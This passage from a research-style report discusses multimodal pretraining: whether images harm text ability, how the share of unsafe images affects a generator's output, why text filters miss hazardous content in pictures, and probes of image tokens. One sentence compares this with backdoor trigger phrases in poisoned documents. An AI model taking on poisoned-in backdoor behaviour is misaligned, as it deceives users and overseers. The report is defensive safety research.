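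One of the planning tests, Blocksworld, asks for a series of moves that turns one arrangement of blocks into another. The model trained on pictures solved 27.6% of the problems and the one trained on padding solved 21.0%. The padding model more often gave a legal plan that didn't reach the goal (1,121 times against 523). The model trained on pictures more often attempted an impossible move (882 times against 427), typically picking up a block that had another on top of it, despite having trained on millions of pictures. Training on still pictures may be a poor way to learn what happens when things move, though Wu and colleagues didn't compare it with training on video.

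### Sizes, methods and missing sound

In all three experiments, adding a large quantity of images to pretraining caused little or no loss in text performance, but the effect on other abilities was uneven. The agreement is more convincing because the two teams, one at Meta and New York University and the other at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, used different architectures and loss functions.

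However, the models are small. The main comparisons stop at 3 billion active parameters and about a trillion tokens, and a benefit that appears only at 3 billion parameters could grow, level off or vanish in a model a hundred times larger. Wu and colleagues also say they haven't established whether a second run would give the same results. The findings may not apply to late fusion either, since those models learn language first.

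These experiments provide no evidence about the effect of adding sound. Speech might behave like captions and harm text prediction somewhat, since it consists of words in an unusual style. Music and traffic noise might behave more like silent video. Testing this would require the same kind of control, with the sound replaced by padding.

### Unsafe images in the training data

None of the three comparisons tested whether images made a model more dangerous. The best evidence on that comes from image generators. *No Safe Dose*, also covered in the section on toxic text, found that filtering out unsafe images reduced unsafe output but didn't eliminate it. The experiment is also one of the few to measure how the amount of bad data matters.

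The researchers trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter generator on seven collections of images, most of which differed in their share or number of unsafe images. An automated judge had labelled every image for violence, sexual content, weapons and other categories. Each trained model then generated 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts designed to elicit unsafe images.

| Training images | Share unsafe | Number unsafe | Unsafe output |
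|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 5.0% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

Two image collections contained the same 96,000 unsafe images, but training on the one with 1 million images led to much more unsafe output than training on the one with 7.9 million. When the researchers instead kept the share of unsafe images at 1.2%, cutting the collection from 7.9 million images to 1 million made no significant difference, although it left only an eighth as many unsafe images. A collection of 100,000 images with the same share did worse, possibly because training on so few images makes a poorer model overall. So the share of unsafe images matters more here than their number, at least with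 a million images or more. With poisoned documents, the number mattered more than the share. A likely reason is that a backdoor's trigger phrase appears in no clean document, so clean text doesn't weaken the link between the phrase and the behavior it triggers. But a prompt about a street fight resembles the captions of many harmless pictures, and these weaken the effect of the unsafe ones.

With harmless prompts, about 1% of the output was unsafe whatever the training data, so ordinary users would hardly have noticed a difference. A developer who tests a generator only with such prompts would conclude that filtering achieves nothing. The filter did not measurably reduce image quality.

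Even with no flagged images in training, one output in six was unsafe. The researchers looked for the source of the remainder:

- Missed images can't explain much of it. A majority of three other judges called only 1.0% of the remaining images unsafe.
- The training images had themselves come from image generators. Training on 1.5 million real photographs that had passed the filter made matters worse, with 23.1% unsafe output.
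- The generator used a separate, ready-made language model to interpret prompts. Replacing it with one trained for safety lowered the rate to 9.6%.

The last result means that some of the unsafe knowledge came from a component that the image filter did not affect. The rest seems to come from the generator's ability to combine harmless elements.

Fine-tuning on a small set of safe photographs raised the unsafe share by 8.7 percentage points in the model that had trained on no unsafe images. That would bring it to about 25%, close to the models with the worst training data. Part of the rise may be due to the switch from synthetic images to real photographs, which had also raised the unsafe share in pretraining. Either way, developers can learn little about the model customers will use from a safety test done before fine-tuning.

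### What a text filter can't catch

The filters for biological weapons described earlier work on text, so they cannot search a silent video of someone working at a laboratory bench or a photograph of a page from a manual. A model may still be able to read the photographed page. The largest model in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* gave exactly the right answer to about 40% of questions about text in pictures.

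A filter could read the captions instead, but people caption what they find worth mentioning, so images that should be removed could pass with a caption like "Day three in the lab". In a video, the order of the steps might be informative even though no single frame looks suspicious. A judge that checks one image at a time would then have the same weakness as a text filter that checks one document at a time. The developer would have to run a vision model over the pictures, transcribe any text in them, and look at stretches of video as a whole, which would take far more compute than a word search.

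Automated judges of images also disagree widely. In *No Safe Dose*, the main judge flagged 1.2% of the images, but removing every image that any of four judges flagged discarded 14.7%. Those judges were looking for visible things such as nudity and weapons, and it is much harder to judge whether a photograph of glassware reveals anything hazardous.

How much a model learns from such pictures depends partly on the loss. If the model predicts only text, as in both experiments by Wu and colleagues, a picture affects training only to the extent that it helps predict the words around it. A text filter that removes the dangerous words should then also remove much of what the model would have learned from the picture. A model that must also predict images, like those of Tong and colleagues, learns from every frame, with or without accompanying text.

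The padding experiment is somewhat reassuring. Average language scores, which included tests of general knowledge, were about the same with and without the pictures, so the models don't seem to have learned many facts from the pictures that they could state. But the models were small, and the tests covered topics that the text already covered thoroughly. A better test would use facts that a filter had removed from the text but left in the pictures. For example, one could remove medical text, as Rathi and Radford did, then add medical illustrations and measure how much medical knowledge they restore.

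A vision encoder can also bring unwanted knowledge into a multimodal model. Tong and colleagues used SigLIP 2, which had already been trained on a large collection of images and text, so filtering their own corpus could not change what the encoder had learned. A developer who wants to keep a subject out of a multimodal model has to know what the encoder was trained on, or do without an encoder, as Wu and colleagues did. An advantage of late fusion is that the developer can test the text-only model for dangerous knowledge before adding images, then test it again afterwards. Native pretraining does not allow this because it has no text-only stage.

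### Where the model processes pictures and words

A model that handles both pictures and words might have a single "knife" feature that is active for both the word and a photograph, or a separate feature for each. This matters for safety because a probe trained on text would detect a knife in a picture only if the word and the picture share a direction. Similarities between separately trained vision and language models make shared features plausible in a model trained on both, but don't guarantee them.

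Tong and colleagues examined a coarser question, which is whether the same parts of the network handle both kinds of data. They used a mixture-of-experts model with 13.5 billion parameters, in which each layer sends a token to 16 of 256 experts. For each expert they compared $R_{\text{text}}$, how often text tokens go to it, with $R_{\text{image}}$, how often image tokens do:

$$S = \frac{R_{\text{text}} - R_{\text{image}}}{R_{\text{text}} + R_{\text{image}}}$$

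An expert that receives 6% of text tokens and 1% of image tokens scores 5/7, or 0.71. The researchers classified experts scoring above 0.5 as text experts, those below −0.5 as image experts, and the rest as mixed.

Most experts specialised in text, although training included a penalty to encourage equal use of all experts. Text experts dominated the early layers, and image and mixed experts became more common in later layers. So the model seems to process text and images separately at first and combine them later. Describing an image and generating one used nearly the same experts, with a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer.

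This suggests where to look for shared features, but the counts don't identify any. A mixed expert might still represent words and pictures in different directions. A more direct test for shared features would be to fit a probe to text about knives and then apply it to pictures of knives. The experts are also divided by kind of data and not by subject, so the division doesn't help a developer switch off a subject such as virology, which the modules in GRAM allow.

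The padding experiment offers indirect evidence of sharing. If training on pictures improves a model's answers to text questions, the model must be able to use at least some of what it learned from them when it processes text. Wu and colleagues leave open how this works inside the model. Their pairs of models would be useful for finding out, because a feature that appears only in the model trained on pictures must result from either the pictures or chance.

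Simple probes work on image tokens. Tong and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to their model's internal activity, and these identified the object in a photograph slightly more accurately than classifiers fitted to the output of the model's encoder, SigLIP 2, which had an accuracy of 86.3%. Most of that information therefore came from the encoder, and the rest of the network preserved it. The encoder also discards detail, so an image is harder to reconstruct from its later layers, even though those layers are better for identifying what the image shows. If a multimodal model overlooks something small, the fault may lie in the encoder, where a researcher who studies only the language model's layers won't find it.

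Finding a direction for a concept doesn't always make it possible to control the model's output. *No Safe Dose* identified a direction for unsafe content in the output of the component that interprets prompts, and removed it. The share of unsafe images didn't fall (it was 15.6% before and 16.8% after), which suggests that the behaviour arises elsewhere in the generator.

Researchers could look for shared features without choosing a list of concepts beforehand by fitting a sparse autoencoder to both text and image tokens. Reusing an autoencoder from the original language model after late fusion calls for caution, because training on images might make it less accurate, as further training did in the experiments on models trained on their own text.

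Pictures also make it harder to trace a model's answer back to its training data. If it learned a fact from a diagram, OLMoTrace has no passage to match. Influence functions could in principle cover images, but with 256 tokens for every frame of video, there would be a very large number of candidates to check.
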